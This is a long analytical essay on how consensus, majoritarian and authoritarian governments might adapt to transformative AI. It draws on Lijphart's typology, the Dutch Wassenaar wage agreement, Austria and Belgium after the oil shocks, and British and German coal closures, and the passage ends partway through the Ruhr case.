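# Which political institutions can adapt fastest to transformative AI without losing legitimacy

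## Three kinds of government, and what counts as fast and legitimate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought the term into use in 2016. It is defined by a system's effects rather than its abilities, so a mediocre system that replaced most office workers would count. If a change of that size comes within years rather than generations, governments will have to make large decisions quickly, and the losers will have to accept those decisions, or at least not overturn them at the first chance.

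Governments face three kinds of decision about AI. First, they may have to limit acute risks, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The harm may be irreversible, the immediate burden of the limits falls on a handful of companies, and a few weeks can matter. The second kind is governing deployment, which means deciding where and on what terms firms and public offices may use AI in fields like hiring, medicine and policing. That work affects thousands of organisations and is never really finished. The third is how to help people whose work AI replaces, which takes money, offices to pay it out and some agreement about who pays. This most resembles what governments did after earlier economic shocks, meaning sudden changes, largely from outside the political system, that make many existing jobs, firms or policies unsustainable. A state may be quick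 at one of these tasks and slow at another, since it can issue an emergency order with a signature but needs staff to run a retraining programme.

### Consensus and majoritarian democracy

*Patterns of Democracy*, by the political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012), gives the standard account of how democracies differ. It distinguishes them by their answer to who should govern when the people disagree. Majoritarian democracy favors the majority and concentrates power in the winning party. Consensus democracy aims to include as many people as possible, so it treats a bare majority as a minimum and shares power among many parties and groups.

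Lijphart derives ten institutional differences from that contrast. In data on thirty-six democracies, from 1945 at the earliest to mid-2010, they form two separate clusters, one concerning executives and parties and the other concerning federal and unitary government. A country's position on one poorly predicts its position on the other.

| Dimension | Feature | Majoritarian end | Consensus end |
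|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and parties | Cabinet | One party with a bare majority | Broad coalition |
| | Cabinet and parliament | Cabinet dominates | Balance of power |
| | Parties | Two | Many |
| | Elections | Winner takes all | Proportional |
| | Interest groups | Free-for-all competition | Organised bargaining with government |
| Federal and unitary | Territory | Centralised | Federal, decentralised |
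| | Legislature | One chamber | Two equal but different chambers |
| | Constitution | A simple majority can amend it | Only a special majority can amend it |
| | Constitutionality of laws | Parliament has the last word | Courts have the last word |
| | Central bank | Under the cabinet | Independent |

Lijphart scores each feature numerically. For parties, he uses the "effective number", which is one divided by the sum of the parties' squared seat shares. Two equal parties give 2, and a small third party adds only a little. For elections, he measures the gap between parties' vote shares and seat shares. He then puts the scores on a common scale and combines them to place each country on both dimensions relative to the group average. "Consensus" and "majoritarian" are therefore the ends of a scale, and most democracies have some traits of each.

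Britain lies near the majoritarian end of both dimensions. In 2005 the Labour party won 355 of 646 seats in the House of Commons with 35.2 per cent of the vote. A cabinet with such a majority can normally pass its bills, and the House of Lords can delay most of them by no more than a year. New Zealand was even more majoritarian before 1996. Single-party majority cabinets ran the country from 1935 to the mid-1990s, it had no upper house after 1950, and in 1978 the National party took 51 of 92 seats although Labour had won more votes. The first proportional election, in 1996, put six parties in parliament and led to a coalition cabinet. New Zealand moved away from the majoritarian end only on the executives and parties dimension, because parliament still has a single chamber and the state is still centralised.

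Switzerland is in the opposite corner, more than one and a half standard deviations from the average on both dimensions. Its four main parties share a seven-member executive. The two chambers have equal powers, and a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters as well as a majority of the cantons, which lets small cantons with less than a fifth of the population block it. (Switzerland does depart from the model in one respect: its supreme court cannot strike down federal laws as unconstitutional.)

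The Nordic countries and the Netherlands share power differently. They have many parties, proportional elections and regular bargaining between governments, unions and employers, but they are unitary states, and Denmark and Sweden each have a single chamber. Agreement may take a long time, but once the parties reach it, few other bodies can block it. The Netherlands is nearer the middle of the federal-unitary scale, because its senate can reject bills and its constitution is hard to amend. Lijphart thinks this difference between joint and divided responsibility best explains why democracies vary along two dimensions rather than one. It may matter more for speed than the main contrast between majoritarian and consensus government. A Swiss minister has to negotiate with other parties and interest groups, as a Danish minister does, but also has to get past the cantons and, often, a referendum.

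Lijphart tested the old belief that majoritarian governments make policy more effectively because they can decide alone. He grants that they may decide faster, but argues that fast decisions need not be wise, that alternating parties undo each other's work, and that policies with broad support are more likely to stay on course. He compared democracies on seventeen measures of performance, controlling for economic development and population. On an expert-rated index of government effectiveness that runs from −2.5 to 2.5, the average consensus democracy scored about 0.25 points higher than the average majoritarian one. Its inflation was almost three percentage points lower, and economic growth did not clearly differ. The effectiveness result is fairly weak, because it is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction.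 None of the seventeen measures covers how long decisions took.

Critics have challenged both Lijphart's theory and his numbers. In *Power concentration and power diffusion*, Bernauer and Vatter review these criticisms, including the German political scientist Manfred Schmidt's point that majoritarian systems can change policy more quickly in a sudden crisis. Other critics in their review object that Lijphart mixes institutions with behaviour. A reformer can enact a proportional electoral law but cannot simply enact a habit of forming broad coalitions, which depends on how politicians behave. In *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy*, Coppedge (2018) replaced Lijphart's indicators with similar ones, mostly from the democracy database V-Dem, and found three or four dimensions, which changed with the sample of countries. Coppedge concludes that the concepts of consensus and majoritarian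 democracy are not generally useful.

Bernauer and Vatter's results are more favourable to the typology. They rebuilt it with data from 1990 to 2022 and four dimensions, adding presidential power and direct democracy to versions of Lijphart's two, and found the patterns largely stable. They also found that democracies had become more alike, moving on average towards more proportional power-sharing. Any sensible index would separate Britain from Switzerland, but the order of the countries in between depends a good deal on who does the measuring. The labels are safest as a rough description of who has to agree before a government can act, and a small difference in score between two countries should carry no weight.

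### The United States and the European Union

Two of the most important actors in AI, including the United States, fit the scheme badly. The United States has winner-takes-all elections and two large parties, but also strong federalism, two powerful chambers, judicial review and a constitution that is very hard to change. Lijphart groups it with Canada as majoritarian on parties and elections and consensual on the federal dimension, though the president dominates Congress less than a Canadian prime minister dominates parliament.

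Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines veto players as individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. He separates institutional veto players, such as presidents and chambers, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition. An American bill needs the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override the president. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis pairs the United States, which has two weak parties, with Denmark, which has one chamber and many strong parties, as cases that the usual labels do little to explain. The ease of changing policy depends instead on how many actors hold a veto and how far apart their views are. The United States therefore has the adversarial politics of a majoritarian system without its ease of legislating. Presidents often get round this by signing executive orders, but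 a successor can revoke an order as quickly as it was signed.

The European Union bargains like a consensus democracy. Each member state has a seat on the European Commission, the EU's executive, and most laws need the approval of both a directly elected parliament and a council of national ministers. Every member must consent to changes in the founding treaties. Lijphart uses the EU as one of three model cases of consensus democracy, along with Switzerland and Belgium, though he notes that it is not a sovereign state. This matters here because the EU can write binding rules for companies across a continent, but it relies on national authorities for much of the enforcement, and its member states pay unemployment benefit. So the EU belongs with the consensus democracies in a comparison of AI rules, but a comparison of help for displaced workers should mostly cover national governments.

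### Authoritarian states

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections. The most important distinction here is the political scientist Barbara Geddes's, between single-party and personalist regimes. In a single-party regime, such as Vietnam or China after Mao, a party organisation with its own procedures and local branches controls appointments and policy. In a personalist regime, such as Russia under Vladimir Putin, to take a common example, one individual controls them regardless of what the party or the army thinks. These are also matters of degree. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and many scholars see Xi Jinping's rule as a move towards the personalist type.

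The difference between party rule and personal rule affects what happens after the government gives an order. A ruling party has officials in every district who can carry out a policy, and it can outlive its leader. A personal ruler may make a decision in an afternoon and reverse it the next week, and subordinates who fear that ruler have good reason to hide bad news.

A common view is that authoritarian states move faster than democracies. Lorna Enow, a student of public policy at Oxford, calls this a "democracy speed gap". In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow writes that China's government could decide on a Monday to build a new AI model into its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. The example is a useful illustration of the worry, but Enow cites no case where this happened, and argues that such speed lets errors pile up. Checking whether authoritarian governments act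 that fast requires the dates of their decisions and of the actions that followed.

### Measuring speed

"Fast" can refer to at least two intervals. The decision lag is the time from the official recognition of a problem to a binding decision about it. Binding decisions include statutes, decrees and signed collective agreements, but not strategy papers or summit declarations. The implementation lag is the time from that decision until it takes effect on the people or firms it covers. Durability is whether the policy survives the next change of government or the first serious opposition.

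A government that decides quickly may still be slow to put its policy into effect, and the policy may not last. In an invented example, two governments announce in the same month that AI is putting large numbers of clerks out of work. The first has a solid majority and passes a wage-insurance law in two months. But no agency exists to run it, so the first payment goes out twenty months later, shortly before an election that the opposition wins on a promise of repeal. The second government negotiates with unions and employers for ten months, and the opposition helps write the terms. It then takes three more months to start payments through existing unemployment funds. The first government decides eight months earlier, but the second has a working policy nine months earlier and still has it after the next election.

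| | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Total | After the next election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First government | 2 months | 20 months | 22 months | Repealed |
| Second government | 10 months | 3 months | 13 months | In force |

This pattern need not hold in practice. Some governments are slow both to decide and to deliver. When a risk is acute, a rough order issued today may also be more useful than a sound law passed next year.

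The definitions also have weaknesses. Decision lag is measured from official recognition, so a government that denies a problem for five years and then acts in a week has a short lag. The date of the first credible warning is therefore worth checking too. Durability is also hard to compare. Lijphart points out that Switzerland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had no complete turnover of government between the late 1940s and 2010. A Dutch policy may last because everyone accepts it, or only because the cabinet always includes one of the parties that passed it. In an authoritarian state, the nearest equivalent of a lost election is a new leader or a wave of unrest.

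### Legitimacy and its signs

Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a government has the right to decide, even when a decision goes against them. Writing about European integration, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided it into two kinds, based on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from having a say, above all through elections, and output legitimacy comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of the EU, later added throughput legitimacy for the process in between, which depends on whether officials work openly, give reasons, answer for mistakes and listen to those affected.

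A law on the use of AI in hiring, for example, has input legitimacy if an elected parliament voted for it, throughput legitimacy if job-seekers and employers could see the drafts and object, and output legitimacy if hiring becomes fairer or at least no worse. Schmidt argues that a good procedure cannot make up for a bad policy, but a corrupt or secretive procedure can discredit a good one. That makes speed risky, because consultation and published reasons are the easiest things to cut when time is short, and the people harmed by those cuts are the most likely to notice.

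Nobody can observe acceptance directly, so researchers have to infer it from what people do and what they tell pollsters. Votes are the most consequential sign, but each election covers many issues. Protests show that some people care intensely, but not how many agree with them. Compliance, such as paying a tax or following a rule when evasion would be easy, is good evidence only where penalties are light. Pollsters can ask people directly whether they trust the government, but the answers may have little to do with any one policy. Under censorship most of these signs are much less reliable, and a lack of protest may reflect fear as easily as consent. Policy reversal comes last but is often the clearest sign that the public did not accept a policy, provided that public opposition caused it rather than new evidence.

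Britain's poll tax, which Lijphart cites as the disastrous product of a fast decision, left nearly all these traces. Margaret Thatcher's government published its plan for a flat-rate local tax on adults in 1986, and the tax was in force across Great Britain by April 1990. Millions of people did not pay, a demonstration in London turned into a riot, and the Conservatives fell far behind in the polls. Thatcher lost office that November. Four months later the Conservatives, still in government, announced that they would scrap the tax. The council tax replaced it in 1993 and has outlasted several changes of government.

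## The oil shocks of the 1970s and bargained adjustment in small consensus democracies

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output, and the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. It more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Countries that imported oil became poorer, and someone had to bear the loss through lower wages, lower profits or higher public debt. Where every group tried to keep its old share, wages and prices drove each other up and firms closed.

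If the economist Mancur Olson was right, consensus democracies looked badly placed to settle who should bear the losses. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that stable societies accumulate organised interests, such as unions, cartels and professional associations, that gain more from fighting over the national income than from adding to it. A union whose members earn 1 per cent of that income gets the full benefit of any privilege it wins but bears only about a hundredth of the damage to the economy, so it gains from the privilege until the damage is about a hundred times the benefit. Olson added that such groups decide more slowly than the people and firms in them, because the members have to agree first. His main example of the resulting rigidity was Britain.

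Three years later the political scientist Peter Katzenstein made nearly the opposite claim in *Small States in World Markets*. He compared Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland with five large industrial countries. The small states depended too much on trade to shut out foreign competition, so they kept their markets open, compensated people who lost from this and adjusted their industries gradually. They did this through democratic corporatism, regular bargaining among government, unions and employers. Looking back on the book in *Small States and Small States Revisited*, Katzenstein (2003) calls a shared sense of vulnerability the most important cause, ahead of size itself.

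Olson's and Katzenstein's theories conflict less than they seem to. Olson made an exception for "encompassing" organisations, which represent so much of the economy that they have reason to avoid harming it. If a federation's members earn a third of the national income, for example, they also bear a third of any damage it does. Katzenstein argues that such organisations are the norm in small states. If so, bargaining should help a country adapt only where the organisations involved represent most of the people who will bear the burden.

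### How a tripartite agreement works

A tripartite agreement is a bargain between the government, trade unions and employers' organisations. After an oil shock, it has to solve a coordination problem. Each union may accept that wages in general are too high, but a union that limits its pay demands alone makes its members poorer and changes little else. National federations can get unions to accept pay rises below inflation all at once, and profits then recover enough for firms to keep staff and invest. In return, employers offer shorter hours, training or promises about jobs, and the government may add tax cuts or protect benefits.

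Workers give up pay now for jobs that may never come, and nobody can write an enforceable contract for how many people a country's employers will hire. Workers can believe the employers' promise mainly because the same federations meet again next year. Employers who just keep the savings can expect strikes and higher claims in the next round. Income support also gives people who lose their jobs a stake in the deal. They lose less, their union still represents them, and they have less reason to back a party that promises to cancel the deal.

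Federations also have to get their own members to keep to what they agree. Dutch law makes this easier, as Hartog (1999) explains in *Whither Dutch Corporatism?* An employer who signs a collective agreement with one union must apply it to the whole workforce, and the minister of social affairs can extend an industry's agreement to firms that never signed. But these rules cannot restrain wages when the labour market is tight enough. In 1963, with unemployment below 1 per cent, union members demanded much more than their federations had agreed, employers paid it, and the national system of wage guidelines broke down.

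The level at which unions bargain may matter too. In 1988 the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill argued that very centralised and very decentralised bargaining both restrain wages better than anything in between. If the workers at one bakery win a large rise, the bakery has to charge more than its rivals and loses customers, so some of the workers soon lose their jobs. If all bakery workers win the same rise, every bakery charges more and the public pays. A federation of the whole workforce cannot shift the cost of a rise to outsiders, because its own members pay the higher prices.

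Calmfors and Driffill ranked seventeen rich countries by how centralised their wage bargaining was and found the worst employment results around the middle, where they placed the Netherlands and Belgium. With only seventeen countries, a few disputed rankings can change the result. The political economist David Soskice objected in 1990 that employers coordinated wages closely in Japan and Switzerland, which Calmfors and Driffill had ranked as decentralised. Reclassifying those two countries removes much of the evidence that decentralised bargaining works well.

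### The Netherlands from the oil shock to Wassenaar

Before the oil shock, Dutch unions and employers already negotiated through the Foundation of Labour, a private body in which each side held half the seats. In December 1972 they signed a "social contract" with the government for the following year. It limited wage rises to 3.5 per cent but added compensation for price increases, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Netherlands ‘freeze’*. Under that kind of compensation, a jump in the price of oil directly raises wages.

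For most of the next decade the two sides could not agree on how to stop this. Joop den Uyl's five-party cabinet, which had taken five and a half months to form in 1973, spent natural gas revenue on job creation and investment subsidies. Gas exports kept the guilder strong, which hurt other exporters, and the combination became known as the "Dutch disease". Later cabinets tried to cut the deficit and failed. Industrial relations also worsened. Van der Hoek (2000), in *Does the Dutch Model Really Exist?*, reports that the Netherlands lost 170,000 working days a year to labour disputes in the 1970s, up from 69,000 in the 1960s.

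Meanwhile the government imposed wage measures six times between 1974 and 1982, freezing pay or banning automatic cost-of-living increases. It could issue these orders quickly, but it had to keep issuing new ones. Hartog thinks they increasingly frustrated both unions and employers. Around 1980 the two sides reached an accord on wage restraint. The largest union federation, the FNV, then rejected it, as an employers' official recalls in Zeggenschap's *Een historisch weekje* (2017).

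Ruud Lubbers became prime minister in early November 1982, and on 24 November the union and employer federations concluded the Wassenaar agreement. Lubbers was prepared to intervene heavily in wage setting, and the Economic Policy Institute's *The disease that became a model* attributes the deal to the unions' fear of losing their influence over pay. Hartog puts more weight on the steep rise in unemployment, and adds that the old bargaining bodies were still available. The two sides reached the deal without coming to share an outlook. Van Zweeden (1982), in *Nieuw sociaal-politiek compromis*, observed that only a day earlier they had still held their familiar opposing views of government policy.

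The agreement, the Stichting van de Arbeid's *Centrale aanbevelingen inzake aspecten van een werkgelegenheidsbeleid* (1982), fills two pages and contains no target for wages or jobs. The federations recommended that negotiators in each industry share out the available work, for example through shorter hours and part-time jobs, without raising firms' costs. They let those negotiators decide whether pay increases already written into contracts should help fund this. They also urged the cabinet to allow free bargaining.

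In practice, unions gave up automatic compensation for inflation. Employers stopped resisting shorter hours, and the average working week fell to 38 hours, according to Eurofound's *Dutch unions end policy wage restraint*. The government signed nothing but stopped setting private-sector wages, which in effect made it a third party to the deal. Contracts for nearly half the workers under collective agreements soon included shorter hours, as Kösters, van Diepen and colleagues (2021) found in *A Flexible Country in the Making*, a study of the FNV's archives.

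The Dutch took more than eight years from the first wage order in 1974 to reach a bargain, but then began to carry it out within months. The bargain also lasted. The federations updated it in 1989, 1993 and 1997, and three successive cabinets, two centre-right and one centre-left, kept to broadly the same economic course.

### What happened to wages and jobs

Dutch negotiated pay rose by 5 to 15 per cent a year in the 1970s. Langenberg and van der Zwan's *Wassenaar Agreement marks turning point for labour market* reports that it never rose by more than 5 per cent a year in the twenty-five years after the agreement. Hartog reports that Dutch wage costs per unit of output were the same in 1996 as in 1981, while Germany's had risen by 40 per cent. But Dutch real wages had already stopped growing in the late 1970s, so rising unemployment had begun to restrain pay before the federations agreed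 to do so.

Employment grew slowly after the Wassenaar agreement. The International Institute of Social History's *Polder Model* credits the agreement with 8 per cent more jobs, many of them part-time and badly paid, after real wages had fallen by a further 4 per cent. Three years after the agreement, unemployment was still around 15 per cent by the count then in use. It fell sharply only later, and by 1999 it was 3.9 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent in the European Union as a whole. Even then, the number of full-time jobs was about the same as in 1970, because nearly all the growth was in part-time and flexible work.

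The Dutch Central Planning Bureau modelled the effect of wage restraint on unemployment. It estimated that if wages had kept their 1979 share of private-sector income, unemployment in 1990 would have been 275,000 higher than the actual 419,000. But in the same model, high unemployment accounted for three-quarters of the fall in that share, which leaves much less for any agreement to explain. The shorter working week probably did little to reduce unemployment. In one estimate that Hartog cites, higher hourly costs and a larger labour supply cancelled more than four-fifths of its potential effect.

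The burden was uneven. The government cut public-sector pay by 3 per cent in 1984 and then froze it. It also cut the adult minimum wage by 3 per cent and the minimum for young workers twice, by about 10 per cent each time. Public employees went on strike for weeks in late 1983, but the cuts went ahead, and no later cabinet restored the old link between public and private pay.

Some of those who lost out under the bargain had little say in it. Kösters and colleagues show that FNV leaders recognised by March 1983 that employers might fill the freed hours with temporary and on-call staff. Women in the federation, who were more likely to end up in such jobs, set up a working group that year and pressed for a tougher response. The leadership gave priority to shorter hours, and the number of registered flexible workers grew by more than 200,000 between 1983 and 1990. The bargain kept the support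 of its insiders, but that is poor evidence of what people on the edge of the labour market thought of it.

### Workers on disability benefit

The largest hidden cost was in disability insurance. A scheme that began in 1967 paid fully disabled workers 80 per cent of their lost earnings. Assessors also had to consider the state of the labour market, so a worker with a bad back and no prospect of a suitable job could qualify for a higher benefit than the injury alone would justify. This gave employers an attractive way to shed older staff without a dispute, and it suited many of the workers too.

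Unions and employers ran the disability scheme together through industry associations. Every industry paid the same premium, so an industry that sent many workers onto benefit passed most of the cost to the others. Sickness insurance had separate premiums for each industry, so costs could not be shifted in the same way. This closely resembles the behaviour Olson predicted, and it occurred within the institutions that were supposed to prevent it.

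The share of Dutch workers on disability benefit reached 13.5 per cent in 1984. On a measure comparable across countries, it was 8.9 per cent of the labour force in the Netherlands in 1990, and between 3.3 and 4.2 per cent in Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Britain. Van der Hoek sees no reason to think the Dutch were so much less healthy, and cites estimates that between 12 and 50 per cent of recipients were really unemployed. The cost is also uncertain. Van der Hoek puts disability benefits at 7.7 per cent of GDP in 1992, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Disability Insurance in the Netherlands* puts disability pensions at a little over 4 per cent at their 1990 peak.

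Reform was slow, partly because unions and employers could undo it. When the government lowered the benefit to 70 per cent of earnings in 1987, they topped it up through collective agreements, which gave 88 per cent of employees a supplement by 1989. The government tightened the medical criteria in 1993 and had younger recipients re-examined. Repairing this part of the system also meant taking power away from the parties that had negotiated Wassenaar. After a critical parliamentary inquiry, the government removed unions and employers from the running of social insurance between 1995 and 1997.

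### Austria and Belgium

Other small states responded at very different speeds. The figures below are approximate unemployment rates, as a percentage of the labour force, and national definitions varied.

| Country | 1973 | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Belgium | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Austria acted fastest, and it needed no new institutions to do so. It already had a single union federation, compulsory chamber membership for employers, and a joint commission on wages and prices that had been meeting since 1957. The government let its deficit grow in 1975, and state-owned firms kept workers they did not need. Unions lowered their wage claims over the next few years, which helped the central bank hold the schilling close to the German mark.

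Austria also shifted part of the burden of adjustment onto foreign workers. Their number fell by well over a third between 1973 and 1984, as permits ran out and people went home. They had no vote and little influence in the unions, so their departure caused almost no political trouble. The quick bargain also postponed some of the adjustment by a decade. In 1985 the state-owned steel group lost so much money that the government had to restructure it and cut jobs after all.

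Austria is also an awkward example of consensus democracy succeeding. The Social Democrats governed alone from 1970 to 1983, with a parliamentary majority for all but the first year. Austria therefore combined organised bargaining between unions and employers with a cabinet that could pass its own laws. This may be faster than bargaining among coalition parties and interest groups at the same time.

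In Belgium, wages rose automatically with prices, unions were split between rival federations, and disputes between Flemish and French-speaking parties kept bringing cabinets down. After 1975, the national union and employer federations did not reach another general agreement until 1986. In February 1982, a new centre-right coalition under Wilfried Martens obtained special powers from parliament to act by decree, devalued the franc by 8.5 per cent and suspended the automatic wage increases. Belgium took about as long as the Netherlands to change course, and in the end its government imposed the change.

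Denmark, later known for combining easy dismissal with generous benefits, also did badly in these years. Its wage bargaining was among the most centralised in Europe, but talks broke down repeatedly and parliament imposed settlements in 1975, 1977 and 1979. Klausen (1987), in *State-Capacity between International Markets and Corporatism*, still summarised Katzenstein's seven countries, including Denmark, as all doing well economically. Katzenstein's systematic data stopped around 1980, before unemployment peaked in several of these countries.

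### Would these countries have done well anyway?

A handful of cases cannot show whether consensus democracies generally perform better. Lijphart's regressions cover more countries, but they measure results over decades rather than responses to a particular shock. The table shows twice each of Lijphart's coefficients, which is how he approximates the gap between an average consensus democracy and an average majoritarian one.

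| Measure | Countries | Consensus compared with majoritarian | Significance (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1981–2009 | 20 | 3.6 points lower | 5 per cent |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 | 29 | 1.6 points lower | Not significant |
| Inflation, 1981–2009 | 26 | 3.0 points lower | 5 per cent |
| Growth per person, 1981–2009 | 28 | 0.1 points higher | Not significant |
| Growth per person, 1991–2009 | 31 | 0.3 points lower | Not significant |
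| Satisfied with democracy, 1995–96 | 17 | 13 points higher | 10 per cent |
| Satisfied with democracy, 2005–07 | 19 | 8 points higher | 10 per cent |

Only the inflation result is both large and fairly steady across periods. The advantage on unemployment halves and is no longer statistically significant when the sample grows from 20 countries to 29. The two satisfaction figures, which bear most directly on legitimacy, are large but come from very few countries, and neither would be significant in a two-tailed test even at the 10 per cent level. They also measure satisfaction with democracy in general, which is quite different from willingness to accept a pay cut.

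The earlier studies that Lijphart reviews had mixed results. Markus Crepaz and colleagues found lower inflation and unemployment in rich countries with consensual institutions, while Richard Rose and Francis Castles found no significant difference between proportional and other electoral systems. Anderson (2001) and Armingeon (2002) repeated Lijphart's original analyses and did not find support for his claims. The results are also hard to apply here because Lijphart's index combines organised bargaining with coalitions and proportional elections, any of which could explain a good result.

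Small, rich countries where people trust each other might have done well under almost any institutions. Lijphart controls for size and wealth but not for trust, and samples of 17 to 36 countries leave little room for more controls. The methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba made a related criticism of Katzenstein's book, arguing that the small states it covered were too similar to isolate what caused their success. Katzenstein concedes that adding countries such as Ireland, Finland or New Zealand would have strengthened that part of the argument.

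Several of these countries had bitter domestic conflicts between the wars, and Austria had a brief civil war in 1934, so cooperation was not simply an old national habit. Citizens of the small European states later reported high and stable confidence in their institutions. Katzenstein attributes this confidence to decades of compensation and to electoral systems that produce fewer outright losers. The causation could also run the other way, since trusting people are easier to bargain with.

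Schwartz, however, argues in *Small States Rearview* that managing an economy this way requires a degree of expert control that can undermine its legitimacy and feed populist revolts. In 2002 Dutch voters gave 26 of 150 parliamentary seats to the new party of Pim Fortuyn, who had attacked the closed politics of the established parties. But Fortuyn's appeal had more to do with immigration than with wages, so the election only weakly supports Schwartz's view.

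Size and wealth do not explain the differences among the small states. Austria and Belgium were both small and rich in 1973, but by 1979 Belgium's unemployment rate was four times Austria's. The Dutch federations failed to agree in the 1970s and succeeded in 1982, although the country was much the same size and had the same electoral system and Foundation of Labour throughout. By 1982, unemployment was climbing steeply and a new prime minister was ready to set wages without the federations.

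## Deindustrialisation in the 1980s: imposed change in Britain and New Zealand, negotiated closure in the Ruhr

Wage restraint after the oil shocks spread a loss thinly across a whole workforce, whereas the decline of an industry concentrates it in a few places, where people lose their jobs entirely. Britain and West Germany both had coal mines that could no longer compete with imported fuel. Their industries were once about the same size, with 253,000 people employed in German hard coal in 1970 and 237,000 in British coal in 1980. The British government closed most of its pits within fifteen years, over the resistance of the miners' union. German governments negotiated each reduction with the union and took until 2018 to complete the closures. In New Zealand, single-party cabinets opened almost the whole economy to competition in a few years, and voters then replaced the electoral system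 that had produced those cabinets.

### Britain's pit closures

The state had owned Britain's mines since 1947 and ran them through the National Coal Board. During the 1960s the Board cut about 300,000 jobs without a national strike over closures, because most miners could still move to another pit or find other work nearby. Both kinds of job were scarcer by May 1979, when Margaret Thatcher took office. She also faced a dangerous opponent in the National Union of Mineworkers, whose pay strike in early 1974 had led Edward Heath's Conservative government to call an election that it lost.

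Thatcher's first attempt to close pits failed. A 1980 law required the National Coal Board to stop relying on operating subsidies within about four years, so in February 1981 the Board proposed closing more than twenty pits. Miners walked out, and within days ministers promised more money and the Board dropped the plan. The government then spent three years building up coal stocks at power stations. It won the 1983 election with a majority of 144 seats on 42 per cent of the vote. It also appointed a new Board chairman, Ian MacGregor, who had already cut British Steel's workforce by more than half.

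On 6 March 1984 the Board announced that it would close about twenty pits within a year, cutting some 20,000 jobs. Cabinet papers released in 2014 showed that MacGregor privately planned to close 75 in three years. The union's president, Arthur Scargill, had claimed much the same at the time, and the Board had denied it.

At its peak the strike involved 142,000 miners, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2025). The union never held a national ballot, most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the power stations did not run out of coal. Police arrested more than 11,000 people. In June 1984 they charged a mass picket at the Orgreave coking plant near Sheffield. The riot trials collapsed, and in 2025 the government announced a public inquiry into what happened at Orgreave. The miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement.

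The government owned the industry and controlled parliament, so no one could formally veto the closures. The union had something close to a veto as long as it could cut off coal to the power stations, and the government needed three years of stockpiling to end that threat. Most of the public accepted the closures, though the people they hurt most did not. In a Gallup poll in December 1984, 51 per cent of respondents sympathised mainly with the employers and 26 per cent with the miners, and the Conservatives won again in 1987.

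In October 1992 the majority turned against the government as well, after it announced that 31 of the 50 remaining pits would close, with the loss of 30,000 jobs. Large crowds marched in London, Conservative members of parliament objected, and within a week the minister responsible, Michael Heseltine, had suspended most of the closures. In December the High Court ruled that ministers and the state coal company had unlawfully ignored the miners' right to consultation. Most of the 31 pits still closed within a few years. The government sold what remained of the industry at the end of 1994.

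### The coalfields afterwards

Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, traced what happened to the miners who lost their jobs. Their method, labour-market accounting, starts from the fact that every lost job must be matched by a change elsewhere in the figures. Suppose a coalfield loses 1,000 jobs and only 200 more men register as unemployed. The other 800 must have found local work, started commuting, moved away or left the labour force, and researchers can use census data to count each group.

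Recorded unemployment accounted for little of the job loss. The main response was a surge in the number of men who stopped looking for work, mostly on incapacity benefits, which the state pays to people whose health keeps them from working. Dutch employers had used disability insurance in much the same way. *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) extended the accounts to 2004 and found that men's employment had recovered strongly, but that twenty years after the strike the new jobs had still not made up for the old ones.

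*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024), the most recent survey, puts official unemployment in the former coalfields at 3.7 per cent in 2023, slightly below the national rate. But 11.3 per cent of working-age adults there claimed incapacity benefits, compared with 8.1 per cent nationally and 5.8 per cent in South East England. The survey also estimates how many claimants would have jobs in a fully employed economy, using the most prosperous areas as a benchmark and adjusting for differences in health. If they are counted as unemployed, the 2022 rate was 7.3 per cent of working-age adults in the coalfields and 5.8 per cent in Britain as a whole.

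Nearly all the former miners have now reached pension age, so most of today's claimants never worked in a pit. Fothergill and colleagues attribute this to competition for jobs, in which healthy ex-miners took work that other people might have had. Over time, the people left without work were increasingly the less healthy, women as well as men. The coalfields still have only 57 employee jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 73 nationally.

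It is harder to say how much of this the speed of closure caused. The Centre for Cities, a think tank, argues that the gap in jobs and pay grew mainly because of location. Pit villages grew up where the coal was, while newer businesses want to be near large numbers of skilled workers. Two villages in Fothergill's survey support this. Aylesham in Kent lost its colliery in 1987, and by 2021 its employment rate was 76 per cent, above the average of 71 per cent for England and Wales. Maerdy, at the head of a Welsh valley, lost its colliery in 1990, and its rate was 53 per cent. The same government had closed both pits at about the same pace. A slower closure would have kept Maerdy's miners in work longer, without changing the village's distance from jobs in Cardiff.

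### Closing the Ruhr's mines

Cheap imported coal and oil began to undercut German mines in the late 1950s, and about 60,000 miners marched in Bonn in September 1959. The industry then shrank faster in absolute numbers than at any later time. *Coal transition in Germany* (Brauers, Herpich et al., 2018) puts its workforce at about 600,000 in 1957 and 290,000 in 1967. West Germany was close to full employment for most of that decade, and many miners found other work, as British miners did in the same years. The recession of 1966–67 made finding other work much harder.

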